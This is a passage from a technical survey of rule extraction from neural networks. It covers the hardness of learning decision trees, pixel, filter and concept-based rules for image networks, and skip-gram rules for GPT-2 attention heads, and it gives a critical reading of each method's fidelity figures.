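| Digits (MNIST) | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
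| Car evaluation | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.18 | 0.0 |
| DNA promoters | 99.1% | 96.4% | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Proteins (E. coli) | 96.8% | 96.5% | 0.145 | 0.06 |

For 128 inputs, a complexity of 0.7 corresponds to roughly a 45-of-90 rule and 0.06 to a 3-of-9 rule. On MNIST, the much shorter rules lower fidelity by less than one percentage point.

These percentages are averages over separate rules for each output unit, which makes the rules look better than they are. Each digit accounts for about a tenth of the images, so a rule that always answers "no" for a given digit would match its unit on about 90% of them, or about 97.5% for the 40 people in the face data. If the ten digit rules are each wrong on 1.3% of images, and on different images, at least one rule is wrong on 13%. An assessor would need the share of images on which the rules together give the same digit as the network.

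The network trained on an autoencoder was the exception. Rules described its hidden layers better than those of the ReLU network, but no rule of any complexity described its output layer accurately. Odense and d'Avila Garcez leave the reason open. Training all layers together may make the last hidden units separate the classes. An autoencoder learns nothing about classes, so the network's output layer may have to combine many weakly relevant units.

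Odense and d'Avila Garcez caution that their search is heuristic. Sorting by weight gives the best M-of-N rule if the inputs are binary, independent and equally likely to be true or false. But if the two inputs with the largest weights are nearly always true together, the second adds little information, and an input with a smaller weight might be more useful.

The researchers therefore compared their sorted M-of-N search with CORELS, an algorithm that finds provably optimal rule lists, on small networks. For the first layer of a network that rates cars, CORELS reached 93.4% fidelity and the M-of-N search 90.3% at similar complexity. For the second layer, the figures were 99.05% and 98.4%. On the DNA network, CORELS ran out of memory. The M-of-N search thus came within about three percentage points of the optimum where the researchers could compare the two, but they could not make that comparison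 on the MNIST networks, where the search failed.

### The difficulty of finding a small tree

A better algorithm would not always help, because finding a small decision tree is hard even when one exists. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) shows this for functions that some tree with s leaves computes exactly. Finding a tree with s leaves whose error is below a fixed constant is NP-hard, even if the algorithm can run the function on any input and sample inputs from operation.

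An efficient algorithm for this task would also give an efficient randomised algorithm for SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Every problem in the class NP would then have an efficient randomised algorithm, and few computer scientists believe this is possible. The result holds even if the algorithm receives a full description of the function, so access to a network's weights does not remove the difficulty.

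The proof starts from another hard problem, vertex cover. Given n points and m lines between them, the task is to find the smallest set of points that touches every line. Koch and colleagues construct a function with one input per point. It outputs 1 when exactly two inputs are on and a line connects their points. If k points can touch every line, some tree for this function has at most k + m + mn leaves. If at least k′ points are needed, every tree has at least k′ + m leaves.

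With 100 points and 300 lines, these bounds cannot distinguish a cover of 50 points from one of 60, because a cover of 50 allows up to 30,350 leaves and a cover of 60 requires only 360. Padding the function multiplies every term in the bounds except mn. With a factor of 10,000, a cover of 50 points allows a tree with at most 3.53 million leaves, while a cover of 60 requires at least 3.6 million. The size of the cover can therefore be determined from the size of the smallest tree. A further step extends the argument from exact trees to approximate ones.

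Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) proved in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* that it is still NP-hard to find a tree within any constant factor of the smallest size, such as twice or 100 times as many leaves. A much faster algorithm has existed since 1989, but its tree can have about n^(log s) leaves, where n is the number of inputs and s is the number of leaves in the smallest tree. For 100 inputs and a smallest tree of 16 leaves, that could be on the order of 100 million leaves.

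These are worst-case results and don't show that any particular network is hard to describe. If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, a 2022 algorithm finds small trees in almost polynomial time. Boix-Adserà's algorithm is also consistent with the worst-case results, because it requires a special property of the network's activations.

Checking whether an extracted rule set may ignore an input can also be hard. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves that this check is coNP-complete when the function is given as a compact circuit, which makes it as hard as proving that a Boolean formula has no solution. The paper also examines a decision tree that classifies digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce the tree's output on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary to reproduce it for all 4^16 possible combinations of values.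 A rule set that matches a classifier on all the test data can therefore omit inputs that matter for other data.

Researchers looking for circuits, small subnetworks that carry out a particular task, face a similar search problem. A network with 1,000 connections has 2^1000 possible subnetworks, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) cites a proof by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham that finding the smallest suitable one is intractable. Practical methods use approximations, and their results can be unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that the circuits one such method finds change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts.

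### Effect of the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some results on small trees assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is stronger than the assumption that NP problems are hard. ETH stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that needs only about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, points out that the consequences of ETH may still be true, but ETH no longer supports them.

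The table groups by assumption the results that Koch and colleagues prove or review. NP ≠ RP means some NP problems have no efficient randomised algorithm. "Queries" means the method can run the function on chosen inputs.

| No efficient method finds | Access | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| the smallest tree | queries | NP ≠ RP | stands |
| a tree within any constant factor of the smallest | queries | NP ≠ RP | stands |
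| a tree within a nearly polynomial factor | queries | SAT has no quasipolynomial algorithm | stands |
| a tree within some polynomial or superpolynomial factor | random examples only | ETH | loses support |
| a tree within a quasipolynomial factor | random examples only | a problem called Set Cover is hard to approximate | not settled by the refutation |

OpenAI's algorithm is far slower than a quasipolynomial one, so it doesn't refute the third result's assumption. Extraction methods can query the network, so the relevant results are those that allow queries, and all three of these in the table still hold.

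The 2023 paper also concluded that even a subexponential algorithm for finding the smallest tree was unlikely, because it would yield a subexponential algorithm for SAT. That argument is weaker now that 3-SAT has a subexponential algorithm. But by the same proof, a tree algorithm that takes about 2^(n^0.1) steps would solve SAT in about 2^(n^0.2) steps, still much faster than the new algorithm. The 3-SAT algorithm also doesn't provide a faster way to find small trees, because the proof turns tree algorithms into SAT algorithms, not the reverse.

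### Limits of the algorithm, the rule language and the network

When extraction produces long or inaccurate rules, the cause may be the search algorithm, the kind of rule it is allowed to use, or the network, and each cause has a different remedy.

When a greedy tree learner fails on XOR, the cause is the algorithm, because a tree with four leaves can represent XOR exactly. An assessor can check for this kind of failure by running several learners on the same data, or an exhaustive search if the network is small. If one of them finds a short and faithful rule set, the earlier failure is not evidence about the network.

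Parity shows a limit of the rule language, since no algorithm can build a small decision tree for it, although a two-state automaton computes it. A more recent example comes from Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026), in *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*. They trained models to predict from the coefficients of a fifth-degree polynomial whether it has one, three or five real roots. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives each of the three classes equal weight:

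| Model | Coefficients only | With one added feature |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 84.3% | 89.9% |
| Decision tree | 59.9% | 84.2% |

The added feature counts how often the polynomial's value changes sign from one turning point to the next. Each change implies a root between those points, so one threshold on this feature replaces a complicated curved boundary in the coefficients. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub then extracted a tree from a network with 63 features, and the tree reached 98.9% fidelity, mostly with this feature. This doesn't show that the network trained on coefficients alone had learnt the same feature, because the tree came from a different network.

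Their figures also need some caution. The 63 features include sign counts from Sturm's theorem, which gives the exact number of real roots, so a tree using them should have been almost perfect. The extracted tree had a balanced accuracy of only 84.6%, which suggests a problem with the features or the training. Still, the gain from the added feature is large enough to show how much a tree depends on the features it is given.

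Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studied the opposite task, in which a network with one hidden layer imitates a tree. A tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary, and Kumar proved that no such network with bounded weights can reproduce the jump exactly. But a smooth score with a fixed cut-off can assign every input to the same class as a tree with a single box. Kumar's result therefore shows that two models can agree on every class and still have very different scores, but not that trees fail to imitate networks. If a machine requests human help whenever the network's score is low, rules that give only the class do not describe when it will do so.

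Sometimes no rule language can keep the rules short. Suppose a network has memorised arbitrary yes-or-no labels for 1,000 images. There are 2^1000 ways to label the images, but fewer than 2^500 descriptions of at most 499 bits, whether written as trees, M-of-N rules or automata. Almost every labelling therefore needs a longer description. Larger networks can memorise more labels, so exact rules for them may have to be longer, even with an ideal extraction algorithm.

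Networks that compute useful patterns need not be this hard to describe. The three MNIST networks had the same number of layers and units, but the activation function and training method changed which layers had short, accurate rules. A developer can therefore try to train a network that is easier to describe. An assessor with a finished network cannot tell from a failed extraction which of the three limits applies. Odense and d'Avila Garcez could not determine whether their failure in the hidden layers came from the search or from the networks.

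## Rules from image networks

A rule is only as readable as the features it uses, and the inputs of an image network are pixels. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers. A condition such as "pixel 9,031 > 0.6" is almost meaningless to a reader, because one bright point could belong to nearly any scene. The rules would also have to cover each object in each position, because a slight camera movement shifts every object onto different pixels. Most methods therefore use rules about visual concepts that the network has learnt, such as "bed" or "bathtub".

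### Pixel rules with FidexGlo

Bologna, Boutay and colleagues (2025), in *Fidex and FidexGlo*, nevertheless extracted rules over single pixels from convolutional networks. They first inserted a fixed layer behind the input that rounds each pixel's brightness to one of a limited number of steps. The network can then change its output only where some pixel crosses a step, so threshold rules can follow its decision boundaries exactly. For images of 64 × 64 pixels with 255 steps, there are about a million possible conditions. The extraction works as follows:

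1. Take one training image and start with an empty rule, which covers all training images.
2. Add the condition that most increases the share of covered images to which the network gives the same class as the chosen image.
3. Repeat step 2 until this share reaches 100%, for at most 20 steps.
4. Do the same for every training image. Sort the rules by the number of images they cover, and keep them from the top down until they cover the whole training set.

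To save time, the search ignored a random 80% to 95% of the pixels and thresholds at each step. One extraction still took about 13 hours on 128 processors. These are the average results for VGG, a standard convolutional network:

| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.5% | 96.1% | 96.4% | 6,064 | 5.6 |
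| Happy or unhappy faces | 90.8% | 86.2% | 93.1% | 6,765 | 4.4 |
| Cracks in buildings | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 1,104 | 14.2 |

Six thousand rules are too many to review by hand, and their fidelity to the network is lower than it looks. On the digits, the network correctly classifies about nine in ten of the images that the rules get wrong. When an image satisfies rules for several classes, FidexGlo keeps only the rules for the class the network predicts. Without this step, the rules would probably match the network less often.

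Some of the rules are easy to interpret. One rule for cracks requires a dark pixel near the centre and a bright one elsewhere, and it covers 1,120 test images. The rules for faces are harder to interpret. One rule for happy faces has conditions on the teeth, a corner of the mouth and an eyebrow. In a test image with the head at a slightly different angle, the teeth condition falls on the lower lip and the eyebrow condition on the nose.

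Bologna and colleagues defend pixel rules because nobody has to define concepts in advance. The conditions also have an exact meaning, since anyone can check a pixel's brightness. Rules over concepts are much easier to read, but their conditions are less exact.

### NeSyFOLD: rules over filters

A convolutional network moves small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a map that shows where its pattern occurs. In 2014 Bolei Zhou and colleagues found that filters in the last convolutional layer often become object detectors when a network learns to classify scenes. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, used such filters as the conditions of rules:

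1. Run the training images through the finished network. For each image and filter, reduce the map to one number, its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values).
2. Count the filter as active if the norm exceeds 0.6 times its average over the training images plus 0.7 times its standard deviation.
3. Record the results in a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each image and a column for each filter.
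4. Learn rules from the table with an algorithm called FOLD-SE-M.
5. Replace the filter numbers with words.

FOLD-SE-M looks for conditions that cover many images of one class and few of the others, then learns exceptions in the same way. A typical rule is "class 2 if filter 54 is active and filter 3 is not, unless exception 1 applies", and another rule defines exception 1. With labels, this might become "bathroom if bathtub and not bed, unless exception 1 applies". The rules are in a fixed order, and the first one that holds determines the class.

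The labels come from ADE20K, a collection of images in which people have marked which object each pixel belongs to. For each filter, NeSyFOLD takes the ten images with the highest norms and measures how much of the highlighted area each object occupies. The label names the object with the highest score and any others within a set margin of that score. If cabinets score 0.5, a door 0.4 and a drawer 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives the label "cabinets, door".

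Padalkar and colleagues tested the method on VGG16 networks, using 5,000 photographs for each type of scene and a separate collection of German traffic signs. They also retrained each network with Elite BackProp, a training method that makes only a few filters respond strongly to each class. The table gives averages over five runs. Rule-set size is the total number of conditions, because the paper doesn't give the number of rules.

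| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions | Fidelity after retraining | Conditions after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97% | 92% | 93% | 28 | 93% | 12 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 94% | 84% | 85% | 49 | 87% | 16 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | 92% | 94% | 26 | 92% | 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89% | 79% | 83% | 60 | 82% | 23 |
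| Five types of room | 85% | 64% | 67% | 131 | 70% | 30 |
| Ten types of room | 70% | 42% | 46% | 131 | 49% | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 75% | 418 | 85% | 99 |

The rules describe the network fairly well for two types of room, but for ten types their output differs from the network's on more than half of the images, so an assessor could learn very little about the network from them. The traffic-sign rules make about 12 times as many errors as the network they were extracted from.

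Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to reducing each filter to on or off, which loses more information as the number of classes grows and they depend on more filters. NeSyFOLD also bypasses the final layers, which Odense and d'Avila Garcez found the easiest to describe. It still improved on ERIC, an earlier method of the same kind. On the five tasks with fidelity figures for both methods, NeSyFOLD averaged 73% fidelity with 151 conditions, while ERIC averaged 70% with 235.

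Retraining reduced the number of conditions by about 70% on average, with little change in fidelity on most tasks. For the traffic signs, however, fidelity after retraining had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points between runs. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also uses sparse filters to reduce the loss of accuracy. In both cases, the rules describe a network that the developer has trained for extraction.

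### NeSyViT: rules over a trained concept layer

Vision transformers, which have no filters of this kind, divide an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches. In each layer, every patch can take in information from all the others. A summary vector of 768 numbers collects the result, and the final layer turns it into class scores. A single number in this vector rarely corresponds to one object.

Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, therefore change the network before they extract rules. Their method, NeSyViT, replaces the final layer with a concept layer of 128 units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. They train the modified network to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

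- The contrastive loss is low when images of the same class have similar outputs and images of different classes have different ones.
- The entropy loss pushes each output towards 0 or 1.
- The sparsity loss is the average output, so it keeps most units close to 0.

For an image i and another image p of the same class, the contrastive loss is:

−log [exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ)]

Here zᵢ is the list of outputs for image i, scaled to a fixed length, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other images in the training batch. The entropy loss for a single output z is −z log z − (1 − z) log(1 − z), which is 0.69 at z = 0.5 and 0.06 at z = 0.99. After training, an output above 0.5 counts as true. This loses little information because few outputs are near 0.5. FOLD-SE-M then learns the rules.

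The tasks are the same as for NeSyFOLD:

| Task | Original transformer accuracy | NeSyViT accuracy | Rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 99% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 98% | 99% | 3 | 3 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 97% | 99% | 3 | 3 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 91% | 98% | 5 | 5 |
| Five types of room | 90% | 98% | 5 | 5 |
| Ten types of room | 76% | 94% | 10 | 14 |
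| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 43 | 51 |

These rule sets are short and more accurate than the original transformer on every task except traffic signs. The gain probably comes from the new layer and its training, since the rules receive only 128 true-or-false values. To separate the effect of the layer and its training from that of the rules, Padalkar and Gupta would have needed to compare the rules with an ordinary classifier on the same concept layer.

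The paper doesn't report fidelity, but its accuracy figures put an upper limit on it. With ten types of room, the rules are correct on 94% of images and the original transformer on 76%, so the two must disagree on at least 18%, and the rules' fidelity to the original network is at most 82%. The rules are useful to an assessor only if the developer deploys the modified model, as with networks designed to convert exactly into logic.

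The number of rules also suggests that the concept units may not represent concepts. Most tasks have one rule per class, with little more than one condition each. The contrastive loss rewards the network for giving all images of a class the same outputs, so a unit can learn to recognise a whole class, such as bedrooms. A rule that reads "bedroom if bed" may then mean only "bedroom if the bedroom unit is on". In that case, the layers below have already classified the image, and the rule doesn't explain how.

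For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, NeSyViT extracted these rules:

1. If "bed", then bedroom.
2. Otherwise, if not "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range", then bathroom.
3. Otherwise, if "refrigerator", then kitchen.

Taken literally, the second rule would classify a photograph of a garden as a bathroom. Padalkar and Gupta point out that only the unit labelled "bed" responds consistently to its object, while the other two respond to mixed features. Two of the three labels are therefore unreliable, even though the rule set is 99% accurate.

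### Errors in concept labels

Once the network has computed which filters are active, the rules determine the class, and a logic solver can list the conditions that led to it. But each filter's label is an interpretation based on only ten images. A proof that the rules output "bathroom" only when filter 54, labelled "bathtub", is active would not show that every image they classify as a bathroom contains a bathtub.

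The ten images are also unrepresentative, because they are the ones with the strongest responses. Suppose a filter's norms average 10, with a standard deviation of 4. NeSyFOLD's threshold is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 8.8, which is below the average. If the norms follow a normal distribution, the filter counts as active on about 62% of images, so finding bathtubs in the top ten tells us little about the other images that activate it.

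*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes each unit with a logical combination of concepts instead of a single word, because a unit can respond to several unrelated concepts.

Errors in the filters' labels add to errors in the rules. NeSyFOLD's rules for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens have 85% fidelity, meaning they match the network's output for 85% of images. Suppose a decision depends on two filters, each labelled correctly for 90% of images. If all the errors are independent, the rules match the network and both labels are right for only about 69% of images (0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9).

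Padalkar and colleagues checked NeSyFOLD's labels by hand on three of the tasks, using one rule set per task from each of the two kinds of network. They took test images that the rules had classified correctly, found the rule that had applied to each, and looked at the part of the image that each active filter in that rule highlighted. A label passed if at least one of its concepts was visible there. Labels passed more often with wider margins, but wider margins also put more concepts into each label, which made the check easier to pass. Labels from the retrained networks passed more often even though they contained fewer concepts.

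This check leaves out the cases that matter most to an assessor. It covers only correctly classified images, although wrong labels are more likely to show up where the rules fail. It also covers only active filters, so it can't reveal when the "bed" filter misses a bed, which would make the condition "not bed" true in a bedroom.

NeSyFOLD uses ten images to label each filter, so the 28 filters in the rules for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens need at most 280 images with every object marked. Retraining reduces this to about 100, and NeSyViT needs at most 30 for its three units. The traffic-sign rules contain 206 filters before retraining, so they would need about 2,060 images. Where no marked images exist, Padalkar and colleagues suggest using an automatic segmentation tool.

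A reviewer needs to check 59 random images in which a filter is active, and find no errors, to show with 95% confidence that its label is right at least 95% of the time when the filter is active. Another 59 images with the filter inactive would test for misses. For 28 filters, that comes to about 3,300 judgements, though each only requires saying whether the object is present. Ten random images without an error would show, at the same confidence, only that the label is right at least about 74% of the time.

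Asking a language model for concepts doesn't solve the problem. In *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the language model writes the rules itself, so they don't describe how an image network decides. Sinha and colleagues found that an earlier system, which gave the language model only the class names, proposed "presence of an allergic response" as a condition for recognising a type of blood cell, although no image in the collection shows one. Supplying concepts from training images reduced such errors by up to half.

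### Testing what a unit responds to

A stronger test is to change the image and observe how the unit responds. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested four networks this way, all trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For each image, they added features one by one, starting with the largest contributor to the predicted class, until those features alone reproduced the prediction. The median number needed was between one and seven, depending on the network. They then blurred the region a feature seemed to respond to. If the feature's activation fell below its threshold, they accepted the region as the cause. Otherwise, they enlarged the region and tried again.

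Geng and colleagues found one unit that responded to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular. In another network, a single feature helped explain predictions in 534 classes. One word is unlikely to describe such a feature correctly in every class.

The blur test has three weaknesses. Blurring creates an unnatural image, so the unit may switch off because of the blur itself, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. A large region is also weak evidence, since blurring most of an image would switch off almost any unit. Finally, a person has to decide what the region shows. If it contains a bathtub, a tap and white tiles, the test doesn't identify which of them matters.

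In a study with 465 participants, Geng and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help people predict a network's output on new images. Each person saw examples with one type of explanation or none, then predicted the output for images without explanations.

| Task | Correct predictions without explanations | Correct predictions with VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf (detecting bias) | 68% | 85% |
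| Otter or beaver (finding unexpected strategies) | 89% | 98% |
| Kit fox or red fox (understanding failures) | 86% | 84% |

The explanations helped most where the network had a bias. They did not help people predict when the network would confuse the two foxes, which is the kind of failure an assessor would need to anticipate.

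## Rules from language models

Language models are even harder to describe with rules than image networks. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. It processes text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token.

### Why text is harder

An image network receives a fixed number of pixels, but a text can have any length, and the same phrase can appear anywhere in it. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token texts. Rules for text therefore have to describe patterns such as "this word somewhere before that one". Automata can process texts of any length, but L* would need an impractically large table for a vocabulary of this size.

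A language model also has many more possible outputs. A traffic-light classifier chooses between two classes, while GPT-2 small chooses among 50,257 tokens for each token of its answer. If a rule set picks the same token as the model 99% of the time and the disagreements are independent, it reproduces only about 13% of 200-token answers in full (0.99^200).

The third difficulty is that the features are usually directions in activation space instead of single units. At each layer, GPT-2 small represents a token with 768 numbers, but it can store far more than 768 features in them. A small example with two units and three features shows how this works:

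| Active feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither of the two units corresponds to a single feature (A, B or C). But the weighted sum −0.5 × unit 1 + 0.87 × unit 2 identifies B, because it is about 1 when only B is active and −0.5 when only A or only C is. If A and B are active together, the sum drops to 0.5, so this arrangement, called superposition, works only when few features are active at once.

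A sparse autoencoder searches a language model's activations for such directions. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations and a small number of active features. The reconstruction is never perfect, so rules over these features leave out part of what the model computes.

Single units may be more useful than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the units of a language model's feedforward layers form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. Feedforward layers process each token separately, while the attention layers between them move information between tokens.

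### How an attention head combines features

GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers, each with 12 heads that work in parallel. Earlier research on how features interact took the attention pattern for a given prompt as fixed, so it could explain the model's behaviour on that prompt but not the pattern itself. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Dan Friedman and colleagues looked for rules that describe what a head does on any text.

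Let xᵢ be the activations for the token at position i, and let t be the position of the current token. The head computes a weighted average over all positions up to t:

yₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ V xᵢ

The attention weights aₜᵢ are positive, add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(xₜ · M xᵢ). The model learnt the matrices M and V in training. M determines which earlier tokens receive attention, and V determines what the head copies from them.

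Friedman and colleagues then replaced xᵢ with its features from a sparse autoencoder. Feature k has a direction dₖ and an activation fₖ(xᵢ), which is zero if the feature is absent. A second autoencoder splits the head's output into output features, each with its own direction u. After this substitution, the head's behaviour depends on two kinds of score:

- The value score, value(k) = u · V dₖ, measures how much feature k raises the output feature when the head copies it.
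- The attention score, attn(q, k) = d_q · M dₖ, measures how much attention a token with feature q pays to an earlier token with feature k.

The activation of the output feature is:

max(0, Σᵢ Σₖ aₜᵢ fₖ(xᵢ) value(k))

Feature q, at the current token, is the query, and feature k, at the earlier token, is the key. A researcher can calculate both scores from the weights of the model and the autoencoders, without running the model on any text.

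### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

A query and a key form a skip-gram rule if their attention score is high and the key's value score is positive. For example, the rule "[If] … [then] → feature" describes an output feature in the first layer that activates at "then" if "If" occurred earlier, with any number of words in between.

An absence rule describes a key that suppresses the output feature. Another feature in the first layer activates at the end of web addresses, when the current token is "com" and "://" came before it. It responds less if the address contains "twitter". These are the scores:

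| Key | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The token "twitter" suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from other tokens, because the attention weights must add up to 1. Its own negative value score is tiny. Suppose the exponents in the attention formula are 2 for "://", 3 for "twitter" and 0 for ten other tokens, whose value scores are also 0. Without "twitter", "://" gets 42% of the attention and the sum inside the activation formula is 0.051. With "twitter", its share falls to 20% and the sum to 0.020. If the value score of "twitter" were exactly zero, the sum would still fall to 0.023.

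Absence rules help an assessor because they reveal exceptions that are easy to miss. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. For this feature, they would see many web addresses but none from Twitter, and would probably label it "end of a web address".

A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature in the first layer tends to respond more strongly when the word "games" appears several times. An attention head can count by dividing its attention between a word and the token that marks the beginning of the text. If that token has a weight of 3 and each "games" has a weight of 1, one occurrence gets 25% of the attention, two together get 40% and three get 50%. A feature that activates only above 45% therefore requires at least three occurrences. Counting rules can also compare two words, so that a feature activates only if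 one occurs more often than the other.

### Ranking 10,000 candidate pairs

The autoencoder for the input has 24,576 features, which gives 24,576² or about 604 million pairs of query and key for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues reduced this number before ranking the pairs:

1. Choose the 100 keys with the highest value scores.
2. For each key, choose the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. This leaves 10,000 pairs.
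3. Rank the pairs by weight or by gradient.
4. Keep the best pairs as skip-gram rules, and predict that the output feature is active whenever at least one of them matches the text.

Ranking by weight multiplies the two scores. For the feature that responds to "If … then", some of the results are:

| Key | Query | Value score | Attention score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If | then | 0.139 | 0.132 | 0.0183 |
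| If | Then | 0.139 | 0.089 | 0.0124 |
| If | you | 0.139 | 0.088 | 0.0122 |
| Both | én | 0.108 | 0.076 | 0.0082 |

The last pair would hardly ever occur in English text, which ranking by gradient takes into account but ranking by weight can't. Ranking by gradient multiplies each pair's attention score by a factor m, set to 1, and calculates how much a small change in m would change the output feature on a sample of texts. If a pair never occurs in the sample, changing its factor has no effect, so the pair ranks at the bottom.

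This procedure considers less than 0.002% of all pairs and can miss important ones. It assumes that the feature that attracts attention is also the one the head copies, but a head might attend to the previous token because of its position and then copy the information that this token is an adjective. Two pairs can also have opposite effects on attention. The words "If" and "then" may attract attention while the distance between them reduces it, and a rule with one feature per token can't represent both effects.

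### Results on GPT-2 small

Friedman and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2,048 output features for each of the 144 heads, using two billion tokens of web text. They tested the rules on 100 randomly chosen features per head. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well. Ranking rules by gradient captured more of the activations with fewer rules than ranking by weight, but also predicted more activations that did not occur.

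The rules worked best in the early layers. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules still described them less well. The researchers suspect that the autoencoder features may be part of the cause.

To find absence rules, the researchers took the best query and key for each output feature and looked for a distractor, which is another key with a higher attention score and a negative value score. The paper gives the share of first-layer features with a distractor as either over a quarter or over a third, in different places. The share grows in later layers, and most of the features studied have a distractor. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active in those texts.

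They also tested suppression directly in the first layer by adding the distractor word to the beginning of texts that activated the feature. Each further copy, up to four, reduced the activation, which is good evidence that distractors suppress features. The number of absence rules is less certain, because the search looked at only one pair per feature and required a negative value score. As the Twitter example shows, a key with a value score of zero can suppress a feature almost as much. Counting rules may also be more common than the researchers' few examples suggest.

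### Weaknesses of the test

The test for each feature used about 50 texts that activated the feature most strongly and 50 random texts that didn't activate it. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that such a test rarely includes texts that resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature. For example, few of the random texts would end in "then", so a rule that checked for "then" but not "If" might have scored almost as well as the correct one. The test also left out weak activations, which are far more common for many features and may follow other rules.

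Half of the test texts activated the feature, which is much more than in ordinary text. Suppose a rule set detects 90% of activations and wrongly predicts an activation in 10% of the other texts. In the test, 90% of its predicted activations would be correct. If the feature is active at only one token in 100, just 8% would be correct:

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.083

An assessor would need the result for ordinary text, especially if the feature is supposed to detect something rare.

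The rules also predict only the head's output features, which the experiment did not connect to words. "[Canadian city] … speaks → English" only illustrates what a skip-gram rule could look like. The rule for "If … then" predicts when an unlabelled feature activates. It does not predict the model's next word, which depends on what the later layers do with that feature.

The extracted rules leave out the feedforward layers, which contain about twice as many weights as the attention layers. This matters little in the first attention layer, because each input still corresponds to a particular token. In later layers, the queries and keys are themselves features that need a description. Friedman and colleagues suggest describing them with the previous layer's rules, which would give an approximate and incomplete description if the feedforward layers are ignored.

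Another check would be to repeat the extraction on a transformer with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks. Rules from a random transformer could still describe that transformer correctly, so this check would not test fidelity. But if its features looked as meaningful as the trained model's, an assessor should not treat that appearance as evidence of what the trained model has learnt.

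### The number of rules for a whole model

If every output feature needed 100 skip-gram rules, the attention heads of GPT-2 small would need:

144 heads × 2,048 features × 100 rules = 29,491,200 rules

There would be more rules than weights in the attention layers, which have only about 28 million. Reading the rules at five seconds each would take one person about 20 years of full-time work. The estimated number of rules is too high if many dictionary features are never active, but it also leaves out absence rules, counting rules, the feedforward layers and the extra rules that later layers need, all of which would raise the total.

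Translating the rules of later layers into words would increase the number of rules much further. Each rule in the second layer refers to two features. If each feature needs 100 rules from the first layer, one second-layer rule becomes 100 × 100 = 10,000 rules, and the 100 rules for a single second-layer feature become a million. DeepRED ran out of memory because of the same multiplication.

Larger models have more heads. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers with 96 heads each, so the same calculation gives 1.9 billion rules. Nobody could read them all, but an assessor could use software to find every rule that mentions a particular word, then test the model on texts that match those rules.

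Better rule languages could shorten the list. Sawant and Krejčí describe induction heads, which complete repeated phrases. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt" appears again later, an induction head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word after it, "Sally". A rule with variables describes this in one line: "if A B occurred earlier and the current token is A, predict B". Without variables, describing it would take a separate rule for each pair of tokens, or about 2.5 billion rules for the vocabulary of GPT-2 small. An induction head also needs information from an earlier layer, so such patterns may be one reason skip-gram rules do worse in later layers.

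### Exact rules from small transformers

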